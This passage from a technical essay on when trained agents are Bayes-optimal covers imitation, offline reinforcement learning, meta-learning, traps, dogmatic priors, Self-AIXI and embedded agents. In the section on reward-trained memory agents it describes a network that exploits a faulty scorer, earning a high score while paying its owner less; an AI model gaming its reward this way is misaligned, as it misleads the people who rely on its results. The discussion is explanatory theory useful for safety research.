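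A related error arises when a developer trains a model on records that include their final results, then asks it to continue a record that ends well. Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a goal is itself an action, so conditioning on the goal also gives the model false information about the hidden task. In the casino, only a working B can produce a total of 2 over two pulls. A model asked to continue a record with a total of 2 will therefore pull B first, even if B works in only one casino in a hundred. At those odds, pulling B first and using the result to choose the second pull earns about 0.52 on average, while pulling A twice earns 1.0.

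### Predicting the best action leads to posterior sampling

Ortega and colleagues show that supervised training can teach a network to treat its actions as interventions, if it uses what they call counterfactual error signals. For example, the developer can let the network choose its own pulls while an expert who knows the machine names the right pull at every step. The network's pulls then carry no information about the machine, because the network chose them without knowing which kind it was. Only the payouts do. Under log-loss, the best prediction of the expert's answer is

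π(a | h) = Σ_θ w(θ | h) × P(expert answers a | θ, h).

As Ortega and colleagues remark, sampling an action from this distribution is equivalent to posterior sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis from the posterior and taking the action that would be right if that hypothesis were true. In 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a network, the decision-pretrained transformer, towards this kind of target. It receives interactions from an unfamiliar task as context and learns to predict the optimal action for that task.

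Such a network has Bayesian beliefs, but it isn't Bayes-optimal. Like the gambler who samples from the posterior, it starts with B only 40 per cent of the time and earns 1.016 over two pulls instead of 1.1.

The difference comes from the labels. An expert who knows the machine never has a reason to explore, so the labels never include trying B to find out. The problem can be worse than in the casino. Suppose a note next to the two boxes gives the prize's location, and reading it carries no penalty. The expert already knows where the prize is and never reads the note, so a network trained on the expert's answers learns to give reading a probability of zero. It finds the prize half the time, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent reads the note and always finds the prize.

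The table compares the policies over two and ten pulls. The copy in the fourth row learned from experts who knew the machine, and it treats its own pulls as evidence.

| Policy | Expected return, 2 pulls | Expected return, 10 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows the machine | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Posterior sampling, with a new draw at each pull | 1.016 | 6.40 |
| Copy of the expert that treats its own pulls as evidence | at most 1.04 | at most 5.68 |
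| Always A | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The copy starts with A 60 per cent of the time. It then acts as if B were worthless and never tries it, because B was worthless for every expert who started with A. The training records contain no case of an expert pulling B and getting nothing, so they don't determine what the copy does after such a pull. Its figures are therefore upper limits, which assume that it switches to A. Over two pulls, the deluded copy may slightly outperform posterior sampling, because exploring on the last pull has no benefit and the delusion prevents it, but over ten pulls the copy falls well behind.

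The return also depends on how the developer turns probabilities into actions. If the network always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability, it pulls A every time, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, and never explores. The trained weights are the same as for posterior sampling, but the return over ten pulls drops from 6.40 to 5.0.

### Imitation as a general theory of agents

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, bases a complete theory of agents on imitation with interventions. Like AIXI, his agent starts from a Solomonoff-style prior over programs, but each program generates the whole interaction, including the agent's actions, and the agent has no reward to maximise. It updates its weights on the programs using only its observations of the world, and it chooses each action by sampling from its own prediction of what that action will be.

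Measuring how well such an agent does requires a target other than reward. Ortega uses the counterfactual action, which is what the world would have produced at that point if the agent had not had to act. The setting resembles a textbook in which each exercise is followed by either the printed answer or a blank for the student to fill in. A blank appears with probability ρ. This probability may depend on everything the agent has seen so far, but given that history, whether a blank appears must be independent of what the answer would be.

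The proof has two steps. On the printed answers, the agent is an ordinary Solomonoff predictor, so its total expected excess log-loss is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the program that describes the world. This is the same bound as for the two coins. The coin then carries the bound over to the blanks. Let Δ be the expected excess loss at a given exercise. The exercise contributes ρΔ on average to the total for the blanks and (1 − ρ)Δ to the total for the printed answers. The two contributions differ by a factor of ρ/(1 − ρ), so if this factor never exceeds r, the expected total divergence on the blanks is at most

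r × ln(1/w).

If each exercise has a single right answer, the expected number of wrong answers has the same bound. If the world has a prior weight of 2^(−100) and the coin is fair, the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes on average, however long the book is. If nine exercises out of ten are blank, the limit rises to about 624.

The result covers any computable rule for answering. In one of Ortega's examples, each prompt describes a decision problem and the printed answer is the Bayes-optimal way to act in it. The agent would learn to give such answers. It would just as readily learn a rule that puts safety constraints first, or a bad rule, if the world demonstrated one. In this theory, Bayes-optimal behaviour is one of many patterns an agent might learn.

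Ortega names two ways the guarantee can fail. The printed answers may be unrepresentative, as when a teacher prints only the answers to easy exercises. Or the agent may be able to tell beforehand whether a blank is coming, as students can in most exams because they know they are sitting one. A program could then predict every printed answer correctly and still prescribe something else for the blanks. The bound also assumes that answers keep arriving while the agent is in use. With r = 9, the answer must arrive at least one time in ten, and few deployed systems are sure to receive answers that often.

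Ortega argues that his account fits language models unusually well because they too produce behaviour by continuing patterns. The resemblance is real, but his report contains no experiments, and its agent is as uncomputable as AIXI. He also states that his results do not guarantee optimal reward or safety. His proposal matters here mainly as a rival to the optimal-agent model. Two idealised agents can share a Solomonoff-style prior and use it in completely different ways, so evidence that a network predicts like Solomonoff induction does not show that it acts like AIXI.

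### Learning from recorded rewards

Records can also contain rewards, and a developer can then look for a policy that earns more than the demonstrators did. Say that all the records come from the environment where the agent will work. They rarely settle what that environment is like. What they do is turn the prior over environments into a posterior:

w(ν | D) ∝ w(ν) × Π_i ν(r_i, s′_i | s_i, a_i).

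Here D is the set of records, and each record i contains a situation s_i, an action a_i, the reward r_i and the next situation s′_i. The policy with the highest expected return is Bayes-optimal for this posterior, which serves as the prior at deployment.

So the best policy usually has to keep adapting after training. An optimal policy needs only the current state if the environment is fully known and the agent can see its state. When the data leave the environment uncertain, the policy also needs its history, which contains clues about which environment it is in. Ghosh and colleagues named this situation the epistemic POMDP in 2021. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in, and it is hidden only because the data were limited.

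If earlier gamblers in a casino only ever pulled A, their records contain no evidence about B, so the probability that B pays stays at 0.4. The best policy is to try B and choose later pulls based on the results. A policy without memory cannot do this. If it must also be deterministic, it does best by always pulling A, which earns 5.0 over ten pulls, compared with 6.7 for the best policy. Many methods for learning from logged data penalise actions that the records do not cover. This rules out trying B, though it may be wise where a bad first try does lasting damage.

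*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) turns the Bayesian solution into a working method, SOReL. The method fits an ensemble of neural networks to the records, with each network predicting the next state and the reward, and treats the ensemble as an approximate posterior. It then draws environments from the ensemble and trains a recurrent network, which has memory, to earn as much reward as possible across them. This is memory-based meta-learning with the posterior as the task distribution.

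Their main theorem bounds the regret against an optimal policy for the real environment:

Regret ≤ 2R_max × sup_π √(1 − exp(−I_π / (1 − γ))).

R_max is the largest regret possible, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward counts γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier. I_π measures the error of the learned models. It is the KL divergence between the real environment and a model drawn from the posterior, averaged over the posterior and over the situations that policy π would visit. sup_π means that the bound uses the policy for which this error is largest.

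The bound is informative only when it is below R_max, which requires I_π/(1 − γ) to be less than about 0.29. With γ = 0.99, the average model error must stay below about 0.003 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) say in *SOReL and TOReL*, an earlier version of the work, that the bound is likely to be too conservative for most applications. They forecast performance with the median return across the learned models instead.

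A second theorem gives the rate. For a model with d parameters and N recorded transitions, the expected regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/((1 − γ)N)) once N is large, so halving it takes four times as much data. The theorem requires a smooth model whose parameters the data can identify. A million records of arm A don't identify the parameters of arm B. Averaged over casinos, the Bayes-optimal gambler with those records still has a regret of 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3 over two pulls, the same as with no records. The first theorem also depends on which situations the data cover, because the worst policy may visit situations that no demonstrator reached.

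The experiments used data with good coverage. Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL in five simulated environments, three of them with simple walking or running robots. They collected the data themselves to make it diverse. In the 2025 version, they explain that the data had to include poor, medium and expert performance because the method placed no special prior on the model. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the policy that gathered the data scored about 1,800 per episode. SOReL's policy scored just under 2,500, about 28 per cent short of the best possible on the paper's normalised scale.

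The 2026 version focuses on how well the developers could predict performance before deployment. SOReL's forecasts missed the actual return by an average of 120 for the half-cheetah, excluding the small datasets that the method flagged as unreliable, and by 70 for the hopper, a one-legged robot. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method for estimating a policy's value from records, missed by 470 for the half-cheetah and 550 for the hopper. The range of SOReL's predictions for the hopper stayed wide even with more data.

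These results support using a posterior for forecasting, but they provide little evidence about adaptation after deployment. Fitted Q-evaluation handles only policies that depend on the current state, so for this comparison Fellows and colleagues cleared the recurrent network's memory at every step. They also could not compare the network with an exact Bayes-optimal policy, because nobody can compute one for such environments. They acknowledge that methods with built-in caution can beat SOReL on standard benchmarks, where the records cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

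### Acting in many tasks with a memory

In the remaining kind of training, the network acts for itself. This is memory-based meta-learning with reward as the score. If task ν comes up with frequency w(ν), the average return that training tries to maximise is

J(π) = Σ_ν w(ν) × V(π, ν),

which is the expression that defines the Bayes-optimal policy. No proof like the one for log-loss is needed. If training reaches the maximum and the network can represent it, the result is Bayes-optimal for the task distribution.

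This works only if the score covers the whole episode. If the developer scores each pull only by its own payout, trying B counts as a loss of 0.1 and the optimum is to pull A. Pulling A is also optimal if the developer clears the network's memory between pulls, because the network then can't use what it has learned.

We can also infer less about behaviour from a high score than from a low log-loss. A predictor whose average loss is close to the minimum must, on average, give outputs close to the mixture. But two very different policies may earn almost the same return. Suppose that B pays in 34 per cent of casinos. Trying B first earns 1.01 over two pulls, and pulling A twice earns 1.0. A network within one per cent of the optimum might do either, so a forecast of its first pull based on the optimal policy could be wrong every time. Forecasts are safer where the wrong action would greatly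 reduce the return, because a network with a nearly optimal return can't often take it.

The reward in J(π) is whatever the developer's scoring system awards. If a faulty scorer credits every pull of B with 0.6, regardless of the payout, the optimal network pulls B twice. It scores 1.2 but earns only 0.8 for its owner. The network is Bayes-optimal for the faulty score, and further training would only make this behaviour more reliable.

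Even when the rewards are correct, their size matters. In J(π), doubling all the rewards in one task has the same effect as doubling the task's frequency. Suppose the developer doubles every payout in the casinos where B works. With a single pull, B now earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, while A earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The optimal network pulls B, as it would under the original payouts if B worked in 57 per cent of casinos. An observer who saw only its choices couldn't tell whether the payouts had been doubled or B worked in more casinos. The "prior" of a reward-trained network therefore reflects both how often each task came up and how large its rewards were.

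### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers usually train language models first to imitate text, which is called pretraining, and then with reinforcement learning on many tasks. The optimum of pretraining is a mixture over writers, while the optimum of reinforcement learning would be the Bayes-optimal policy for those tasks and their rewards. A model that reached this second optimum would depart from the mixture wherever a different action earned more reward. How closely real training approaches this optimum depends on several assumptions.

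One is that the developer maximises expected reward and nothing else. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the pretrained probability of answer y and r(y) its expected reward. The developer maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The Gibbs inequality gives the optimum here too, with π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Suppose that the pretrained model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and that the second earns 0.1 more. With β = 0.1, the optimum raises the second answer's probability only to 0.23, so the model still usually gives the worse answer. Without the penalty, the optimum would always choose the better one. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior, but it reweights answers rather than hypotheses about the environment. It provides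 no reason to expect exploration.

Exploration is also useful only if information gained early in an episode can be used later in it. If each episode is one question, one answer and one score, the optimal policy is to give the answer with the highest expected reward given the prompt. Training on long tasks, in which the model runs tools, sees the results and receives a score at the end, comes closer to the gambler's situation. Even then, the model has an incentive to explore only for the current task, and none to gather information for later ones.

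The argument also assumes a fixed task distribution. If the developer drops tasks once the model solves them, or adds harder ones later, w(ν) changes during training. The model is then trained on a series of objectives, and the optimal policy for any one of them may describe the final network poorly.

Finally, the network can learn only from what it tries. If a pretrained model almost never takes an action, its training data can have the same gap as logged data, which interactive training is supposed to avoid. If the network starts out trying B in one episode out of 10,000, a training run of 1,000 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no pull of B. The rewards from a run without B would not favour the policy that earns 1.1 over the one that earns 1.0.

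## Why a Bayes-optimal agent may still do badly

Even if training produces the Bayes-optimal policy for its task distribution, the deployed agent faces only one environment. It may do badly there for its whole lifetime without making any error by the standard used in training, and it may never find out that it is doing badly.

### A trap

A gambler sits in a room with a machine that pays 0.5 per step. A one-way door leads to another room, which the gambler can't see into before entering. Under the gambler's prior, that room pays 0 per step forever with probability 0.6 and 1 per step forever with probability 0.4.

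With n steps left, going through the door earns 0.4n on average and staying earns 0.5n. Waiting k steps before going earns 0.5k + 0.4(n − k), which is still less than 0.5n. The Bayes-optimal gambler therefore stays, whatever the horizon. With the two-armed machine, a longer horizon made a first try worthwhile at lower odds, because a bad result affected only one pull. Here a bad result affects every later step too, so going is worthwhile only if the good room has a probability above one half, however large n is. Staying gives no evidence about the next room, so the probability remains at 0.4 and the gambler makes the same choice at every step.

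| Policy, over 1,000 steps | Return if the next room pays 1 | Return if it pays 0 | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Go through at once | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |

If the next room was the good one, the gambler loses 500 and never learns that the door was safe. Its predictions are still perfect, since it expects 0.5 at each step and gets 0.5. A predictor that gave the truth a prior weight of 0.4 would lose at most log₂(1/0.4), or 1.3 bits, over any number of steps. No such limit applies to the gambler's lost reward, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

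The gambler would explore if it had at least four steps left and could look through a window by giving up one step's reward. With n steps left, looking first would earn it 0.7(n − 1) on average, compared with 0.5n for not looking.

### Guarantees for the long run

An agent can do well on average over a prior and still fail in this way, so theorists have looked for guarantees that hold in every environment of some class. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two such guarantees. Both compare V*(h), the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could earn from history h onwards, with V^π(h), the expected discounted reward of policy π from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall V*(h) − V^π(h) goes to zero in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the shortfall over time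 goes to zero in every environment of the class, which allows the policy to keep making serious mistakes for ever as long as they become rare.

Both definitions measure the agent's shortfall against the best policy available from its current position. If the next room is good, a gambler who stays put falls short by 0.5 per step forever and fails both tests. A gambler who walks into the bad room passes both, because no policy could earn anything there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this oddity and regard it as unavoidable when some mistakes are irreversible.

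Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this can happen even without a trap. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever. The prior assigns a probability of 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each switching step i. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

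At step 0, trying the doubtful action is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for ignoring it. Suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will never give a reward is then 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent keeps getting half the reward it could have had, although trying the action would have meant giving up only one step's reward.

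Lattimore and Hutter show that non-Bayesian agents face this difficulty too. They prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. In the first environment in their proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down", say after step T. A second environment is identical up to T, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 for ever. The policy never makes such a run, so it can't distinguish the two environments, and its shortfall in the second stays at 0.25 or more.

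Weak optimality is possible when discounting is geometric, as in the 0.9 example. One policy that achieves it acts as if it were in the first environment on a list that fits its history, and occasionally explores at random in bursts that grow longer over time. No deterministic computable policy achieves even weak optimality, because an environment can run a copy of the agent's program and reward only the actions that the program would not take. For an agent whose planning horizon grows in proportion to its age, weak optimality can be impossible even without limits on computation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later constructed a weakly optimal policy that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce successive guesses at each action that eventually settle on the right one, but cannot confirm when they have settled.

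An agent can overcome the obstacle to strong optimality by exploring at random. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores less and less often but never stops, so an environment can't be set up to change after its last experiment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, build an agent called Inq on this idea. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more, and it is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its planning horizon stays bounded.

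Meeting the guarantee is dangerous. In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment brings near-maximal reward forever. They then prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning unable to reach anything that could destroy it.

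The reason is that such an agent has to try everything over and over. For any course of action, some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far and gives maximal reward forever once the agent tries that course one more time. An agent that stopped trying would fail in that environment. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable by comparison.

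Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. If Mentee's prior includes the mentor's actual policy and its planning horizon is bounded, its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Its safety depends entirely on the mentor. In the room with the door, a cautious mentor would leave Mentee at 0.5 per step, while a mentor who knew that the next room was good would take it through.

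There is no reason to expect training for average return to produce either kind of asymptotic optimality. If 60 per cent of training episodes have a bad room behind the door, every policy that sometimes goes through scores lower than one that always stays, so an agent trained to the maximum never goes through to find out what is there.

### Priors that freeze the agent

The prior in the door example was moderately bad. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a prior can be much worse and still give every computable environment some weight.

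A "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. This prior combines an ordinary universal mixture ξ with an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The weights of ν and ξ are in the ratio 1 to ε. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so the posterior probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), and the agent keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

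With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to permanent zero reward, so it will accept a reward of 0.02 per step indefinitely, even where another action would have earned 1. Leike and Hutter's example is an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. Under a dogmatic prior, it may get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing.

This bad prior is close to a normal one by the usual measure, because programs for the ordinary universal machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the machine behind the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01. Switching to that machine would add at most about 7 bits to a Solomonoff predictor's total loss, but it can make AIXI lose nearly all the available reward.

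A second construction, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a code that scrambles the agent's actions. Averaged over all codes, the agent's observations no longer depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. If we require a machine to have a short translator to some reference machine, we still have to choose the reference machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because whether it behaves sensibly depends on the machine chosen. They also list exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward learns to predict sequences well, because threats about the future cannot influence it. The Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically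 optimal when the agent can always recover from its mistakes, observes the full state, and plans over a horizon that grows without limit.

For a trained network, the training tasks take the place of the universal machine in setting the prior. A developer could accidentally create a dogmatic prior by using a simulator that ends the episode with zero reward whenever a robot leaves the marked route. The best policy for those tasks never leaves the route, so a robot following it in deployment gathers no evidence that leaving is harmless there.

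### Is a good average enough?

Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic research agenda aims to give AI alignment a mathematical basis, thinks a definition of intelligence should demand more than Bayes-optimality. In her view, an intelligent agent should be effective in all or most environments of some class, whereas Bayes-optimality guarantees only good average performance across them. One of her reasons is that the definition should help explain why intelligence succeeds. Intelligent animals outcompete those that run on instinct, and evolution produced general intelligence in a fairly restricted environment. A guarantee about the average over imaginary worlds does little to explain success in this one. She also describes "Bayesian paranoia", a simple case of the dogmatic prior in which an agent never lifts its left arm because it finds it plausible that doing so leads to hell.

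Her other reason is computational. She thinks that even approaching Bayes-optimality in the limit is feasible only for some classes of environments, such as those without traps, where posterior sampling works, though she says she has no proof of this. She takes the limit as the agent becomes more patient, giving future rewards more and more weight. With the usual limit, taken as time passes, an agent could waste most of its reward before the guarantee took effect.

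The person she is debating would keep something like AIXI with a fixed, well-chosen prior and give up guarantees across a broad class. On this view, such an agent's success would not be a coincidence, because evolution selected the priors that worked from among many, and developers can choose a prior in a similar way. Both sides accept that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in our universe.

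The disagreement is sharpest over traps. Kosoy considers two buttons, one leading to heaven and one to hell, with no way to tell them apart except by pressing one. No agent can do well both in that world and in the one with the buttons swapped, so a theory that guarantees success in every environment it covers must exclude at least one of them. Her interlocutor would keep both and give up the guarantee. Humanity can't learn about nuclear war by trial and error, and an agent that gave a 5 per cent probability to nuclear war being beneficial, and acted on hypotheses drawn from its posterior, might start one. Kosoy replies that such an agent should discard that hypothesis before acting on it. She hopes to describe environments in which an agent can learn enough from each stage to enter the next one safely. Her interlocutor doubts that our world is like this.

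Kosoy also observes that whether something counts as a trap can depend on whether we place the uncertainty in the agent's knowledge or in the world, which weakens the case for regret as a measure. Suppose a coin toss decides what the next room pays when the gambler enters, with the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The gambler faces the same choice with the same expected returns. But there is now only one environment, and staying is the best policy in it, so the gambler has no regret and the door no longer counts as a trap.

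The interlocutor's picture better predicts what a trained system will do, because training also yields only good average performance under a fixed prior. Kosoy's argument bears on whether anyone should want such a system. Her own formal work relies on help from a mentor. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, her agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. Its total regret is finite if the environment has finitely many fully visible states and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

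### Can recorded histories repair the prior?

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, suspects that AIXI could overcome a bad prior if it received long interaction histories before it acted. It might then learn from records what it would fail to learn by exploring. This is unproven, but we can test it on the door example.

Records of people who stayed in the first room don't help, just as records of arm A contained no evidence about arm B. A single record of someone going through the same door is enough for the agent to choose correctly between going through and staying. If the room behind the door is bad, though, someone else had to end up there for the agent to learn this. The agent can't have learned it from its own past, because it would now be in the bad room.

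More often, the records will come from other doors. Suppose each door independently has the same unknown chance of leading to a good room, and the agent initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. If 90 of 100 recorded doors were good, the rule for the coin of unknown bias gives the next door a 91/102 probability of being good, or about 0.89, and the agent goes through. It stays if only 40 of the 100 were good.

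Biased records can make the agent do worse. If people who reached a bad room leave no records, the agent sees only the 40 successes. Unless it allows for the missing cases, it puts the chance of a good room at 41/42 and walks through a door that leads to a bad room 60 per cent of the time.

AIXI also cannot learn from experts' choices. Its environment models give the probability of observations given the actions, so an action in the record is never evidence in itself. If a thousand people who knew what was behind the door all stayed in the first room, an imitator would learn to stay, but AIXI would still put the probability of a good room at 0.4.

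The same conclusion holds even more starkly for the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter's proof shows that records in which everyone follows π, however long, do not weaken the agent's belief that deviating would be disastrous, whereas a single record of a harmless deviation refutes ν. But their theorem covers every computable policy, including "repeat the recorded actions, then do nothing". For any finite history, there is therefore a universal prior that agrees with everything in the history and makes the agent do nothing afterwards, as long as the expected value of doing nothing stays above ε. Records can correct a particular bad prior if they contain the actions that prior treats as dangerous, but no fixed amount of data corrects all bad priors.

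### Learning in place of planning

AIXI plans by searching through all possible futures, while a trained network mostly uses learned responses. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an agent could replace the search with learning and end up performing as well as AIXI. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps two Bayesian mixtures, one over environments and one over policies. The mixture over policies is a model of itself, which it updates on its past actions. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest expected return, assuming that its later actions will follow this self-model.

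This involves only one step of optimisation. The chosen action is at least as good as the self-model's average choice, and the self-model then learns from that action, so small improvements can accumulate. Game-playing systems such as MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves their search selects.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI, measured under the environment mixture, goes to zero in every environment of the class. They assume that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall after an action it wouldn't take is not much larger than its shortfall after the actions it does take. They conjecture that the second assumption holds except in exotic cases. In experiments with practical approximations, the self-predicting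 version beat the planning version in three environments and matched it in two.

Later work disputes how widely the theorem applies. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) cites Wyeth's objection that the theorem's assumptions are unjustified, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, proves that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. The proof covers agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on self-prediction after that. For each number of steps, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal machine for which the agent never comes to act like AIXI.

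For example, suppose an agent knows that leaving a button alone gives a reward of 0.5 per step, that pressing it gives 0, and that two presses in a row lead to a reward of 1 on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, never pressing is worth 0.5, pressing twice 0.81, and pressing once 0.45. The agent's self-model assigns probability 0.9 to "I never press" and 0.1 to "I press only after a press". Pressing now is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.486, so the agent leaves the button alone.

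Both of the agent's hypotheses about itself predicted that choice, so their probabilities never change. If it pressed once, it would in fact press again, but it considers this too unlikely to make the first press worthwhile. Unlike the gambler, who was stuck because of its beliefs about the world, this agent knows the world perfectly and is stuck because of its beliefs about itself.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes that Self-AIXI should take a random action with a small probability ε, and proves that its performance then comes close to optimal in the long run without the disputed assumptions. A random press would free the agent with the button, and random actions would also eventually take the gambler through the one-way door. Without random actions, Self-AIXI does not escape the trap even where the original theorem holds, because it converges to the agent that stays in the first room.

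### When agents predict one another

If the environment contains another agent that is trying to predict a Bayesian agent, the Bayesian agent needs a prior that gives some weight to the other agent's actual behaviour. Theorists call this a grain of truth. AIXI lacks one when it meets a copy of itself, because its hypotheses are computer programs and no program computes AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) approaches the problem with reflective oracles, which are idealised devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Agents with access to a reflective oracle can include one another among their hypotheses, and the paper applies the method to Self-AIXI.

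Meulemans and colleagues change the prior. Self-AIXI's two mixtures are separate, which they call "decoupled", so the agent learns nothing about the world from what it learns about its own policy. Their embedded agent has a single prior over whole universes, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. With this prior, if the universe contains a similar agent, evidence about either agent is also evidence about the other.

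An embedded agent can act differently from one with decoupled beliefs. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 1. An agent with decoupled beliefs defects, because defecting earns 0.3 more whatever the other agent does. An embedded agent that gives probability c to the other making the same choice expects 0.7c from cooperating and 1 − 0.7c from defecting. It therefore cooperates when c is above about 0.71.

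That calculation treats the agent's own choice as evidence, which was the mistake in the example of the prize and the frog. The draw in that example was random, whereas the choices of two copies of one program are connected because the same code determines both. Decision theorists still disagree about whether an agent should act on a correlation that its action does not cause. Two agents with equally accurate beliefs can therefore act differently, and "the optimal policy" is ambiguous in such an environment until someone specifies which of these calculations defines it.

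## Experiments in which the exact Bayesian answer is known

The theory describes the best result that training could reach, and an actual training run may fall short of it. Researchers can measure the shortfall if the tasks are simple enough to compute the Bayes-optimal solution directly. They choose a prior over tasks for which an exact algorithm exists, draw training tasks from it, train an ordinary network on them and freeze the weights. Then they give the network and the algorithm the same new sequences and compare the outputs. The algorithm assumes the same prior that the training tasks were drawn from, so a consistent difference in their outputs must come from the network or its training.

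### Coins, dice and slot machines

Mikulik and colleagues did this for ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, with episodes of 20 steps. The prediction tasks used coins, three-sided dice, and numbers drawn from exponential or normal distributions. At the start of every episode, they drew new hidden parameters, such as the coin's bias, from a fixed prior. The networks were LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory state from each step to the next.

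The three coin tasks show how the training distribution becomes the network's prior. They differ only in the Beta distribution from which the coins' biases are drawn. With a Beta(a, b) prior, the exact probability that the next toss is heads, after h heads in n tosses, is (h + a)/(n + a + b). After two heads and a tail, this is 0.60 for Beta(1, 1), which makes all biases equally likely. It is 0.625 for Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives more weight to strongly biased coins, and 0.33 for Beta(1, 5), which gives more weight to coins that mostly land tails. So networks with the same design must learn to give different answers to the same three tosses.

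Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task and measured their distance from the exact predictors by the amortisation gap, summed over the 20 steps and averaged over 500 episodes. They found the networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact predictors.

For the slot machines, the comparison used average rewards instead, because several policies can be optimal. This is a weaker test, since different policies can earn almost the same reward.

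The benchmark for the slot machines was also slightly less exact. It used Gittins indices, which score each arm using only that arm's record; the agent then pulls the arm with the highest score. The standard indices are optimal for a game that never ends, but these episodes lasted 20 pulls. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the twentieth pull would make up 36 per cent of the total weight in an endless game, so an agent following the indices explores a little too much near the end of an episode. The effect on reward is probably small.

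Mikulik and colleagues also followed the networks during training. Runs from different random starting points behaved differently at first but converged on the Bayes-optimal solution, which they describe as a fixed point of training. In theory, this solution should be a fixed point, because when a network's weights produce the lowest possible average loss, the gradient is zero and further training does not, on average, push the weights in any direction. The experiment shows that ordinary training also reaches such a point on these tasks.

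The experimenters replaced the LSTM with networks that saw only a window of recent steps. Short windows dramatically reduced performance. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode almost closed the gap, but on others the improvement levelled off. Networks that cannot store enough of the past fail the realisability condition, so longer training could not have made them Bayes-optimal.

### Can each agent simulate the other?

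Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the network and the exact agent by treating each as a state machine, with a transition rule that updates its state after each input and an output rule that turns its state into an output. Machine M simulates machine N if we can translate each of N's states into a state of M so that the translated states follow M's transition rule and give N's outputs under M's output rule. Two machines that simulate each other are computationally equivalent.

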